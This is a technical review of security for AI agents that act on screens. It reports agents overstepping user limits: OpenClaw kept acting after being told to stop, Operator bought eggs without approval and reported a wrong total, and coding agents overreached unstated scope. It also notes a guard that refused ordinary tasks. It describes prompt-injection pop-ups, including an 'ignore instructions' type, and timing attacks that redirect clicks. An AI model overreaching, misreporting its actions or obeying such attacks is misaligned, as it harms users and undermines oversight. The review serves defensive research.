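Checks on the vision model's answers gave limited protection. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code caught the fake notice in static Google banners, which sit in a frame labelled "Advertisement", but missed it in another common banner format. A second vision model had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without also blocking harmless pages. An attack that altered the pixels of a banner got past both checks.

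Branch steering still lets an attacker do less than ordinary injection does. Cookie notices are an easy target because nearly every plan handles them the same way. To redirect a bank transfer, an attacker would probably have to predict the plan and cause the vision model to err several times in a row.

#### The OSWorld scores kept and lost

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves small models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on repeated attempts. Judging by the totals, the first three rows of this table use tasks that each agent had already solved without the defence.

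| Agent and tasks | Without the defence | Isolated planner, one attempt | Isolated planner, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 109 tasks | All | 28.4% | 56.9% (five attempts) |
| OpenCUA-32B, 76 tasks | All | 28.9% | 63.2% (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, 60 tasks | All | 41.7% | 65.0% (five attempts) |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, all 339 scored tasks | About 17.7% | 15.0% | 22.7% (three attempts) |

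The 57% is a Pass@5 score. In a single attempt, the isolated version of Claude solved 28% of the tasks. Because no plan depends on an earlier failure, the planner could write five plans at once and run only the best. This would avoid the effects of failed attempts in a live account, but Foerster and colleagues didn't build a way to choose the best plan.

The 19% gain comes from comparing the isolated agent's score with three attempts (29.0%) to UI-TARS's single-attempt score (24.4%). Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as successes by default. Without those tasks, and with one attempt each, the isolated agent scores 15.0%, slightly below UI-TARS's score of about 17.7%.

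The performance loss for stronger agents is probably larger than the table shows. To save money, Foerster and colleagues limited the undefended agents to 15 steps. With that limit, Claude scored 37.7%, compared with its published 58.1%.

Better planners may recover some of the loss. On the 60-task set, three very different vision models scored within 3.3 points of one another, so most of the difference comes from the planner. Of nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 did best, completing 12, and much stronger models have appeared since. The design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version that planned one step at a time, with the contents of the screen hidden, reached similar scores but used 29.6 times as many.

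### Filtering the page

Another group of designs lets the agent see the page as it works but removes or disables the parts that strangers wrote. Prismata does this for browser agents that read the accessibility tree. It treats the page as a tree of elements and traces the path from the top of the tree to each button, link or text field.

Prismata makes two separate judgements about every control. In the first, a model receives only the user's task and the elements on the path, and determines whether the task needs the control. A review elsewhere on the page can't influence this judgement, because the model's input doesn't include the review.

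The second judgement uses an idea from Biba's 1977 model of data integrity, which stops less trusted material from influencing more trusted material. A model labels each element by who wrote it: the site's developer, a user, a marketplace seller or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works from the top down and labels each element before seeing what is inside it. When it reaches a heading such as "Reviews", it labels everything below as user content without reading it. No element can be trusted more than the one that contains it.

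The stricter judgement wins:

cap(e, task) = min(cap_gate(e, task), cap_Biba(e, task))

Here cap(e, task) is what the agent may do with element e during the task. A separate model, which sees only the user's request, decides which sources the task needs, and cap_gate comes from that decision. cap_Biba comes from the labels. Code then removes unneeded content, makes needed but untrusted content read-only, and rejects any action on a disabled control.

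An attacker can influence both judgements only with text that lies on the path to a control and has no warning sign above it. Villa and Tan looked for this arrangement in 5,664 saved web pages. Of 90,408 paths that led to strangers' content, 1,086 also contained a control, meaning something the agent could click or fill in. Of those, 94 had no earlier warning sign, which is 8.7% of the paths with a control and 0.1% of all the paths. Villa and Tan then exclude ordinary links, which shouldn't change anything on a well-built site, and this leaves 15. The counts are estimates because language models did the labelling.

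#### Prismata's test

Villa and Tan tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab, with GPT-5.4 mini as the agent. The attacks were three kinds of pop-up, which either offered a shortcut, claimed that the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. Each figure is the average of three runs.

| Condition | Attack success, without → with Prismata | Task success, without → with Prismata |
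|---|---|---|
| No attack | Not applicable | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

On ordinary pages, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 points, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Under attack, the agent completed about five times as many tasks with Prismata as without it.

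The pop-ups imitate advertisements, which Prismata's rules already remove from most tasks. Villa and Tan compare Prismata only with no defence, so the test doesn't show how well a simple rule against overlays would have worked. In a further test on 20 tasks, the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence fell from between 65% and 100% to zero. If each task ran once, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. The WASP attacks add little evidence, because only one in 21 worked without Prismata.

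Prismata's labels depend on models, and one wrong label can be enough for an attack to succeed. For comparison, an expert spent about 20 hours labelling 20 pages. The expert would also have allowed 98.7% of the elements that GPT-5.4 nano left available to the agent, but the model blocked about 17% of the elements the expert allowed. Prismata handles only text. It also increased the total time spent on model requests to about two and a half times what it was, though some of those requests run in parallel.

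#### Labels from the site's owner

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that site owners mark the regions of a site that hold outside content. The agent sees a placeholder, such as "user comment", instead of the content itself. If it needs the content, it asks a quarantined model a question, and that model may answer only with a number, a date, yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. An answer in one of these forms can't contain an instruction, though it can still be false.

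On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost, and none of a strengthened set of WASP attacks succeeded. The guarantee holds only if the site owner is honest and every element is labelled correctly. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules for each of the three real sites they marked by hand. However, *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) reports that a single wrong label raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% under a defence that only warned the model.

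#### Rules from the web itself

Iqbal's own proposal, INTACT, published in October 2026, records which script created or changed each element as the page loads, rather than asking a model or the site's owner who wrote it. This matters because advertisers and other outside companies often run scripts that write into the site's page, and the browser then treats the result as the site's. Across 1,270 real pages, the browser's usual records missed 58.7% of the elements that outside parties had created or changed.

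INTACT then shows the model one element at a time, along with the user's request and a short log of the operations chosen so far. The log contains no text from the page, so the model never sees an instruction in one element while deciding about another. The harness allows only operations that an element supports under the ordinary rules of the web, so it rejects a click on plain text regardless of its content. It also asks the user before acting on anything from an outside party.

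In the main test, Iqbal told the planning model to obey any injected instruction, to simulate an agent that an attacker had fully persuaded. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, a planner that read the whole page followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks led to a proposed action, and the harness would at most have asked the user to approve it. Most of these proposals were clicks on the attacker's "Continue" button. On the same pages without attacks, INTACT would have asked for approval in 112 of the 1,091 tasks, few enough that users might read the requests instead of approving them by habit.

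The evidence on usefulness is weaker because nobody executed the plans. Instead, a model judged whether each plan selected the right elements. On 3.7% of tasks, it approved only the ordinary planner's plan, but its verdict was inconclusive for about a third of all plans. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans as clearly inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the ordinary planner's. INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a page, compared with 2.5 seconds for the ordinary planner. Iqbal estimates that parallel calls would cut this to about 12.5 seconds but hasn't built that version.

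INTACT trusts whatever the site itself delivers. Shops normally deliver customer reviews from their own servers, so INTACT would treat a stranger's review as the shop's own content, while Prismata would label it as a user's. But Prismata can miss an advertiser's text that a script has written into the page without any visible cue, a gap that INTACT covers.

### One shopping task

Suppose a user is signed in to a shop and asks an agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle under $40.

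With advance planning, the planner writes a program that opens the shop, closes any cookie notice, searches for kettles, uses the vision model to find the one under $40 with the best reviews, and orders it. The planner also adds branches for a sold-out product or a missing search box. Prismata lets the agent work through the page as usual, but removes the advertisements, makes the reviews read-only and disables the account settings. INTACT shows the model only one element at a time, so it can't compare kettles and would need a control on the page that sorts products by rating.

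None of the papers ran this exact task. The entries in the table follow from each design's rules.

| Attack | Advance planning | Prismata | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A review tells the agent to change the account's email address | Blocked, because the plan has no such step | Blocked, because the task doesn't need the settings | Blocked, because the review never reaches the decision about the settings |
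| An advertisement imitates a cookie notice | Can pass, because the plan includes a click on such notices | Blocked if the label is right | The user has to approve the click |
| A review contains a link to a fake shop | Can pass if the vision model mistakes the link for the right button | Blocked if the label is right | Can pass if the shop delivered the review |
| False reviews make a poor kettle look like the best | Passes | Passes | Passes if the shop's ranking counts the false reviews |

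False reviews get past every design because the task requires the agent to rely on reviews. Villa and Tan place false reviews outside Prismata's scope and treat them as a problem for the shop's moderators. Typed answers, as in the masking design, wouldn't help. Even if a quarantined model could only return the name of one kettle from a list of three, false reviews could still determine which one.

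### What the formal results prove

The guarantees so far rest on arguments about how a system is built. Two 2026 papers apply mathematical proof or automated checking to CaMeL-style agents, but neither covers clicks on a screen.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check CaMeL's program before it runs. Their software turns the program into a diagram of states and the possible moves between them, then uses a model checker, a tool that examines every path through such a diagram. The user or developer states rules in temporal logic, which can express requirements about order and time. One rule for payments is:

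AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". The rule requires that whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. For the plumber's invoice, CaMeLoT would reject the program before the agent opened any email, because the program takes the account number from an email. CaMeL alone would find the problem only when the program reached the payment. CaMeLoT also shows the planner the path that broke the rule, so the planner can try to write a program that follows it.

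Rules can also require that something eventually happens, such as closing every ticket that the agent opens. CaMeL can't naturally express such rules because it examines one tool call at a time.

The result applies to the program only if the diagram matches it and the diagram's labels are correct. CaMeLoT keeps the diagram finite by letting each loop repeat any number of times. This can make it reject a safe program because of a path that would never occur, but it shouldn't hide a real violation. CaMeL still checks anything that depends on actual values, such as whether a recipient is on a list, while the program runs. If the rule is wrong, for example because a model mistranslated the user's request into logic, the checker will approve programs it shouldn't.

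Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found gaps in CaMeL's tags. In one example, a program sets a variable to "rich" and clears it only if the bank balance is low. Otherwise, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL never tags the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email whenever the variable still reads "rich". CaMeL's planner writes the program from the user's request alone, so an outsider would have trouble inserting such code, and the example mainly shows that the tags guarantee less than they seem to.

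Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, the LLMbda calculus, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved a property called noninterference. In its simplest form, for trusted inputs t and any two sets of untrusted inputs u and u′:

P(trusted output | t, u) = P(trusted output | t, u′)

An attacker who changes the untrusted inputs can't change the probability of any output that the system labels as trusted. The theorem that proves this also shows that changing secret inputs can't change the probability of any public output. It is stated in terms of probabilities because a language model can give different responses to the same input. It holds for every program in the system's programming language, including agents that write and run their own code. The proof was checked by computer and applies to the actual software that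 calls the model.

The theorem holds only if someone labels the inputs correctly and the tools check labels before they act. It doesn't cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. Programs also need a way to act on untrusted data, or the agent couldn't pay the plumber. The language has a command, "endorse", that marks such data as trusted. After a program endorses an account number, the theorem no longer protects against a false one, though it still protects secrets. An auditor can search the program for each use of "endorse" and ask whether it is justified.

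On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, whereas turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score. Full enforcement therefore need not reduce task completion that much on tasks with named tools.

To use either method on a screen, the harness would first have to translate a click at (212, 340) into a named action such as "place order", much as ceLLMate does for web requests. The guarantee would then also depend on that translation. If a model produced the translation by reading the page, an attacker could try to mislead the model.

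## Acting on a screen that has changed

An agent can read a page correctly, ignore every hostile instruction on it and still click the wrong thing, because the page may change before the click takes effect. The interval between the agent's observation of the screen and its action taking effect is called the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Most of this gap is the time the model takes to choose an action.

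The term comes from operating systems. A program might check that a user is allowed to read a file and then open the file by name. If an attacker makes the name point to a different file between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, apply the idea to web pages and define the failure by two conditions that must both hold:

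s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

Here, s_c is the state of the page when the agent checks it, and s_u is the state when the action takes effect. Bind(a, s) is the element or value that action a refers to in state s. If only a clock on the page changes between s_c and s_u, the click still reaches the same button beside the same price, and nothing has gone wrong.

The agent picks the right target for the screen it saw, but the screen has changed by the time it acts. Perfect grounding would not prevent this error, and neither would a filter for planted instructions, because there are none to remove.

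A clickjacking attack that Jones and colleagues tried on Operator is harder to classify. The user had asked for a summary of a blog's latest post, but the harmless-looking "Enter the blog" button lay exactly over a hidden element from another site, and clicking it triggered a simulated payment. Jones and colleagues attribute the failure to a time-of-check to time-of-use mismatch, because the page may have changed after the screenshot. But in the setup they describe, the hidden element seems to have been there from the start. If so, s_c and s_u were the same, and the attack worked because of the page's layout rather than its timing. A second screenshot would have looked just like the first. The agent needed to check which element would receive the click, which is close to what Jones and colleagues recommend.

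### Accidents without an attacker

Many timing failures happen without an attacker. Jiang and colleagues found an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads late and covers part of the area a reader would click. A person would notice it, but an agent that has already chosen its coordinates clicks the advertisement. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows a phone agent that tried to send a message and answered an incoming call instead. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) also describes inboxes and search results that reorder themselves, and login failures that interrupt a task between two screenshots.

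Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways in which timing can spoil an action:

- Missed: the relevant evidence disappears before the agent observes it.
- Stale: newer evidence is available before the agent commits to an action, but the agent relies on an older observation.
- Invalidated: the action is right when the agent commits to it and wrong when the application receives it.
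- Late: the action arrives after the opportunity has closed.

An agent can avoid a stale action by looking again before it commits. After that point, only faster delivery helps.

Chen and Wang tested agents on five small tasks, such as clicking a notification before it disappears. In one comparison, an agent received the same changing screenshots on the same schedule, but the time it had to act varied. It succeeded 96% of the time when the opportunity stayed open until it acted, and 29% when the opportunity could close while it was thinking. The drop therefore came from the time limit rather than from confusion over the changing images. Benchmarks that wait for the agent to act would miss this weakness.

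Another task was to click a moving balloon. At the higher speeds tested, an agent that aimed at the balloon's original position always missed. When the software moved the pending click to the balloon's latest observed position, success rose to 100%, although the model took just as long to respond. Because the task was designed to make clicks at old positions fail, the results show that outdated positions can cause missed clicks, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary software.

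### Attacks on browser agents

An attacker can cause the same mismatch on purpose. Jiang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls a website the agent visits but not the agent, the model or the browser. The attacker only changes the page while the model is generating its next action, and plants no instructions. This attack is environmental misbinding under the framework of Chen and colleagues, because the agent's goal stays intact.

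The DynWeb benchmark has nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. The ten open-source agents tested on it included sample systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for at most $600 | 10 of 10 |
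| Expiring state | A one-time login code lapses before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases, and the other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) passed only the five layout cases.

Some of these failures are more serious than others. In one test on a real website, the agent must report Apple's share price from Yahoo Finance, and it fails if the price moves before it answers. A person could fail the same way. An expired login code can trap the agent in repeated retries, but it doesn't give an attacker control. Buying the $700 ticket is a clearer harm, and the purchase page in that test doesn't show the new price, so the agent gets no later warning.

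### Attacks on desktops and phones

On a desktop, both web pages and other programs can interfere with an agent. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found that the gap between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then tested three forms of interference, each starting one second after the screenshot: a new window or notice, a hidden window raised over the agent's target, and an invisible change inside a web page. The table divides the first form into the three styles tested, with 45 trials in each row.

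| Interference | Clicks redirected | Actions stopped by Xu's check |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in a corner of the screen | 0 | 45 |
| Warning dialog in the centre | 0 | 45 |
| Window covering the whole screen | 30 | 45 |
| Hidden window raised over the target | 45 | 45 |
| Transparent layer over a web page | 45 | 1 |

In the trials with a raised window, the agent aimed at "Place Order" but its click landed on an attacker's window, labelled in one task as a transfer of $9,999. Only 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none of Qwen3.6-plus's landed on the same window, because those models aimed slightly lower. Xu argues that an attacker who had studied either model would move the window, which is plausible but untested.

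The attacker in this study can already run programs in the user's desktop session. Those programs could often read the user's files or imitate clicks without the agent, so hijacking it may give the attacker little extra capability.

An agent gives an attacker much more on Android, because the system isolates apps from one another and requires permission for sensitive actions, while the agent can tap in any app. Qian and colleagues describe an attack called action rebinding in a paper first titled *Zero-Permission Manipulation*. For example, a user asks the agent to write a note in an app that is secretly malicious. While the model is computing its next action, the app brings a shopping app to the front, with its purchase button where the "new note" button had been. The agent then taps that spot and buys something. Android lets one app open another this way without special permission.

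Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents, whose average gaps ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. The attacks had 15 goals, which included sending a text message and deleting files. All 15 were achieved against two agents, and at least ten against each of the others. The agents' ability to recover from mistakes made longer attacks easier. When an agent noticed that it was in the wrong app, it often returned to the malicious one, which could then redirect another tap.

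Confirmation dialogs stopped some of these attacks. Agents accepted an unexpected deletion dialog in one of 60 trials. When the malicious app first showed a harmless-looking message about clearing cached files, they accepted the deletion dialog in 34 of 60. Only one of the six agents reached 100%, although the paper's introduction describes the result as a rise from 0% to 100%.

### Random changes and timed changes

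Suppose that changes capable of misdirecting a pending action arrive at random, once every 1,000 seconds on average. An agent that takes n actions with a gap of g seconds each is exposed for n × g seconds in total. The chance that at least one action is affected is:

1 − e^(−ng/1000)

With 100 actions and a 3-second gap, the exposure is 300 seconds and the chance is about 26%. The chance rises to about 48% at the 6.51-second average gap that Xu measured, and falls to about 1% at 0.1 seconds. If accidental changes are the only concern, a developer can therefore remove most of the risk by shortening the gap.

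This calculation doesn't hold for an attacker, who can choose when to change the screen. Xu's interference always began one second after the screenshot, and the shortest gap measured on the OSWorld tasks was over three seconds, so a change timed that way would fall within the gap on every action. Shortening a gap from six seconds to three wouldn't prevent this.

An attacker needs to predict when the gap will occur. Qian and colleagues found that each phone agent's timing was stable enough for an attacker to measure in advance on another device. They also observed that making an agent reason longer, which developers may intend as a safety measure, lengthens the gap and makes the attack more reliable.

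### Checking again just before the action

The obvious remedy is to check the screen again after the model has chosen an action. Jiang and colleagues add monitors to the page to record changes to its elements, text and layout while the model is choosing. If the monitors have recorded a change by the time the agent is ready to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

They tested the check on OpenAI's sample agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times. Every case produced a failure without the check, and none did with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A system prompt warning to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model still acted on an old observation.

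These results show that the check prevents wrong actions, but they don't show that the agent can still complete its tasks, because Jiang and colleagues don't report how many it completed with the check on. Cancelling the submission of an expired code, for example, doesn't log the user in. On a page where prices refresh every few seconds, a model that thinks for ten seconds would nearly always find that something had changed. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that routine advertisement refreshes can cause unnecessary pauses.

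Xu's check for desktops compares the old and new screens in three ways:

- It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the planned click and cancels the action if the two images differ too much.
- It compares the rest of the screen and cancels if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably.
- It compares the lists of open windows and cancels if a new one has a suspicious word such as "alert" in its title.

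Only the comparison around the click caught the raised window, because that window was already on the list and changed too little of the screen outside the square. The combined check stopped all 180 visible attacks on Claude and added less than 0.1 seconds per action. Ninety of those attacks were banners and dialogs that had never redirected a click, although the dialogs often prevented the agent from continuing.

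Xu recorded no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but at 95% confidence this rules out only rates above about 9.5%. Even a 1% rate per action would interrupt most 100-action tasks. The trials also ran on a quiet desktop. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, the 0.2% limit equals a square about 64 pixels wide, so a small video playing in a corner could stop the agent repeatedly.

The harness can also correct the pending action instead of cancelling it. Chen and Wang's controller, Chronotope, compares the planned action with the latest screenshot, then keeps the action, updates its coordinates or text, or returns the decision to the model. This is useful when a balloon has drifted or a login code has been replaced. It is riskier when an attacker may control the screen, because the updated position comes from that screen.

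#### The gap that remains

A check doesn't close the gap completely, because the page can still change between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues measured this remaining interval at about 0.13 seconds. To estimate the danger, they assume that the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between a and b seconds. If w is the remaining interval and is shorter than b − a, an attacker who picks the best moment succeeds with probability:

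w / (b − a)

With w = 0.13 and thinking times between 10 and 15 seconds, this is 2.6%. In practice, the attack succeeded twice in 1,000 trials when the page always changed at 13 seconds, and three times in 1,000 when it changed at a random moment in that range. Both rates are low for one visit, but an attacker can try many times.

The formula also implies that irregular thinking times protect the agent. A faster model would have fewer accidents, but if it always finished within the same 0.13-second range, an attacker could hit the remaining interval every time.

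Scripts on a page can normally detect the pointer moving over a button, so if the harness moves the pointer before it clicks, a hostile page could change at that moment instead of guessing when the click will come. Jiang and colleagues tested only attackers who guess the time.

### Identifiers, freezing and combined operations

Another option is to tell the browser which element to click instead of where. The three agents that resisted layout changes in Jiang and colleagues' tests all act this way. If a pop-up covers the element, the click usually still reaches it, and if the element has gone, the action fails harmlessly. An identifier protects the agent only if the system uses it to deliver the action. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every layout case. The phone agent AppAgent picks its target from a list of interface elements but then taps the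 coordinates of the target's centre, and action rebinding redirected those taps too.

Identifiers don't help when an element stays the same but the effect of clicking it changes. A "Buy" button keeps its identifier after the price rises to $700. A script can also leave a button in place and change where its form sends the data.

Freezing the page would stop such changes while the agent acts. Browsers have no general way for an outside agent to do this, so Jiang and colleagues propose a brief freeze limited to the area around the target. A freeze that also covered the model's thinking time would remove more of the gap but could break pages that depend on live updates. Neither freeze would keep a login code from expiring or a price from changing on the seller's server. A frozen page could even mislead the agent by still showing $500 after the price had changed.

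The most complete remedy is an operation that checks and acts in one step. Operating systems already offer this for files. Jiang and colleagues propose an equivalent for browsers, in which the agent submits a click with a condition on, for example, the target's identity, position and attributes, and the browser clicks only if the condition still holds. A condition on the page can't detect a price that has changed only on the server, so for purchases the seller's system has to check the price. Stockbrokers do this with limit orders, buying only at or below the price the customer has set. An airline could similarly accept an order for a ticket at no more than $600 and refuse it if the price had risen to $700.

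| Remedy | What it handles well | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the screen again | Visible changes while the model is thinking | Changes after the check, invisible changes, false alarms on busy screens |
| Acting on element identifiers | Elements that move or that something covers | Changed prices, expired codes, changed destinations |
| Freezing the page | Changes made by the page's own scripts | Changes on the server and in other programs |
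| Checking and acting in one operation | Any change that the stated condition covers | Anything the condition omits, and services that don't offer it |

Invisible changes are the hardest to catch from screenshots. In Xu's web-page attack, a transparent layer appeared over the checkout page and sent the order form to the attacker's address. The screen looked the same before and after, and the screenshot check flagged only one of 45 trials, because of an unrelated animation. Monitors inside the page, like those of Jiang and colleagues, might catch the layer, but neither study tested this. These monitors can't detect a desktop window that covers the browser, so a desktop agent would need both page monitors and screenshot checks. A rule on outgoing web requests, as in ceLLMate, could catch the changed address, but not a click redirected inside a desktop program that sends no request.

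## Keeping the user's limits in force

An airline can hold an agent to a $600 limit if the order states the limit in a form that the airline's system checks. But most limits exist only as sentences in the user's request, such as "draft a reply to my landlord, but don't send it". Constraint retention means keeping such limits in force through every later step.

Retention is separate from task success. Let G be 1 when a state fulfils the goal, and C be 1 when an action respects the limits. For a run of T steps:

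success: G(s_T) = 1

retention: C(s_t, a_t) = 1 for every t from 1 to T

If a user tells an agent to draft a reply without sending it, and the agent writes a good reply and sends it, a grader that checks only the text records a success. But the agent failed at retention (keeping the user's limits in force) when it sent the reply, and deleting the sent copy afterwards doesn't undo that. An agent that does nothing has perfect retention but no success, so a useful test has to report both retention and task success. Chen and colleagues add that the agent should remain recoverable when it is very uncertain.

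### Forgotten, misread or steered past

An agent may send the draft because it lost the instruction, misread what the user wanted, or was persuaded by text planted in the landlord's email.

Agents forget instructions mostly on long tasks, when the history grows too long for the model and the harness compacts it by replacing older steps with a summary. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, quoted by Willison, this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox triggered compaction and the agent lost the instruction. She told it to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing commands. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also relies on her report, so the cause isn't independently confirmed. A stop button in the harness works regardless of the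 model's output, unlike a typed "stop", which is just another message to the model.

Experiments make her explanation plausible. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compares five compaction methods on long tasks with four frontier models. On average, about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that agents that had reliably refused a forbidden action carried it out once the rule was missing from the summary. An attacker can also plant text that makes the summary more likely to omit a rule. The obvious remedy is for the harness to store the user's limits separately and attach them to every prompt. This prevents forgetting, but the agent can still misread a limit.

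Agents often misread users' limits because users leave many of them unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the resulting overreach as a problem of authorisation, not capability, because an agent can finish the task and still do things the user never authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives figures for what appears to be the same benchmark, with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code overreached in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the authorised scope and in 17.1% when it didn't. This suggests that agents recognise stated limits more readily than they infer unstated ones, and that users should state their limits, at least on tasks short enough to avoid compaction.

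*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sets out rules for judging whether a user authorised an action. A question doesn't count as authorisation, even an enthusiastic one. In one example, a user asks about releasing a software package, and the agent answers and publishes the package in the same turn. Describing the action clearly afterwards doesn't make it authorised.

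### Harm from ordinary requests

*LPS-Bench* (Chen, Hu et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 570 long tasks with simulated tools. In one, the user asks the agent to book a row of seats for "the product leads" with "the card we used last time". The account holds several cards and nobody has listed the product leads, so the agent should ask before booking. An AI judge reads the whole run and marks it unsafe if any step breaks the task's safety criterion. The table gives the percentage of runs marked safe.

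| Type of risk | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing unstated details | 7.35 | 26.47 | 5.88 |
| Doing subtasks in an unsafe order | 28.67 | 56.36 | 61.82 |
| Obeying the words against the evident intent | 37.97 | 27.42 | 70.97 |
| Wasting time or money | 40.87 | 89.55 | 95.52 |
| Attacks, average of five types | 32.19 | 82.20 | 95.77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled almost every attack safely but guessed instead of asking in nearly all the ambiguous cases. Resistance to attackers is therefore poor evidence that an agent will ask when it should. Instructing agents to pause for confirmation brought limited and inconsistent gains, even though they do better once someone supplies the missing details.

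The 7.35% figure doesn't apply to everyday requests, because the benchmark's cases were written to be risky. Results for single models are also unstable. Claude was safe in only about four of all 68 cases the first time, but in a rerun of ten of the ambiguous cases, it was safe in six.

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a real desktop with OS-BLIND, a set of 300 tasks whose instructions sound harmless. In some tasks, the danger is already on the screen, such as a phishing page. In others, the agent creates it, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords. Each agent ran each task three times, and the task counted as harmful if any run caused harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caused harm on 73.0% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 48.0%, while most other agents exceeded 90%. Opus caused harm in all three runs on 89 tasks, so its average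 rate per run was between about 36% and 42%.

Many of these tasks test whether an agent notices a scam or a harmful request, so they are only partly about the user's limits. The timing of the refusals is more relevant. When the Claude models refused, they nearly always refused at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered later. They also ran setup scripts in software projects without reading them.

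Splitting tasks into small steps made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to cause harm. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that the model had consistently refused on its own but carried out when another model gave it the subtasks. When they reran these tasks, it caused harm on 27.9% of them with the original instruction and on 79.1% with the list of subtasks. A step such as "type the username" hides the risk that is clear in an instruction such as "log in to the bank and transfer the funds".

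A safety prompt reduced Opus's harm rate on 50 of its worst tasks from 100% to 50%, but reduced Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. MirrorGuard, which checks the agent's reasoning at every step, reduced a small open model's harm rate from 100% to 24%, but it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks.

### Operator's unrequested purchase

In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to grocery services for it, which also gave it access to his saved credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart. While Fowler was away from his computer, it bought a dozen there for $13.19. A tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card app alert.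 Operator reported it afterwards but gave the total as $19.68.

According to Futurism, OpenAI had said at launch that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies this wasn't the only case. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

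Fowler mentions no attacker, and the task was short, so steering and forgetting are unlikely explanations. Operator probably misread "find" as "buy", or judged that the purchase didn't need confirmation. Either way, the safeguard seems to have depended on the same model that made the mistake. A harness that held every order until the user approved it would have stopped this purchase, and so would an account with no saved card.

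### Five forms of oversight

The table lists five common forms of oversight, roughly from weakest to strongest, and applies each to the eggs.

| Form | How it works | Effect on the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The harness records each action | The user can find out what happened |
| Checks after the action | Software or a model compares the result with the request | The user may be able to cancel the order in time |
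| Plan preview | The user approves a list of steps first | Helps if the plan mentions a purchase, or if the harness blocks unlisted steps |
| Step confirmation | The user approves every action | Stops the order if the user notices that click among dozens |
| Approval of high-impact actions | The harness holds certain actions until the user decides | Stops the order, with one question that shows $31.43 |

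Step confirmation covers every action, so an attentive user could stop more actions with it than with high-impact approval. The ranking assumes that real users pay less attention as they are asked more questions.

Someone also has to define "high-impact". *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Accessing private information belongs on the list even though reading changes nothing on the user's computer. In one example of overreach from the study, an agent reads bank activity to help with a trip budget.

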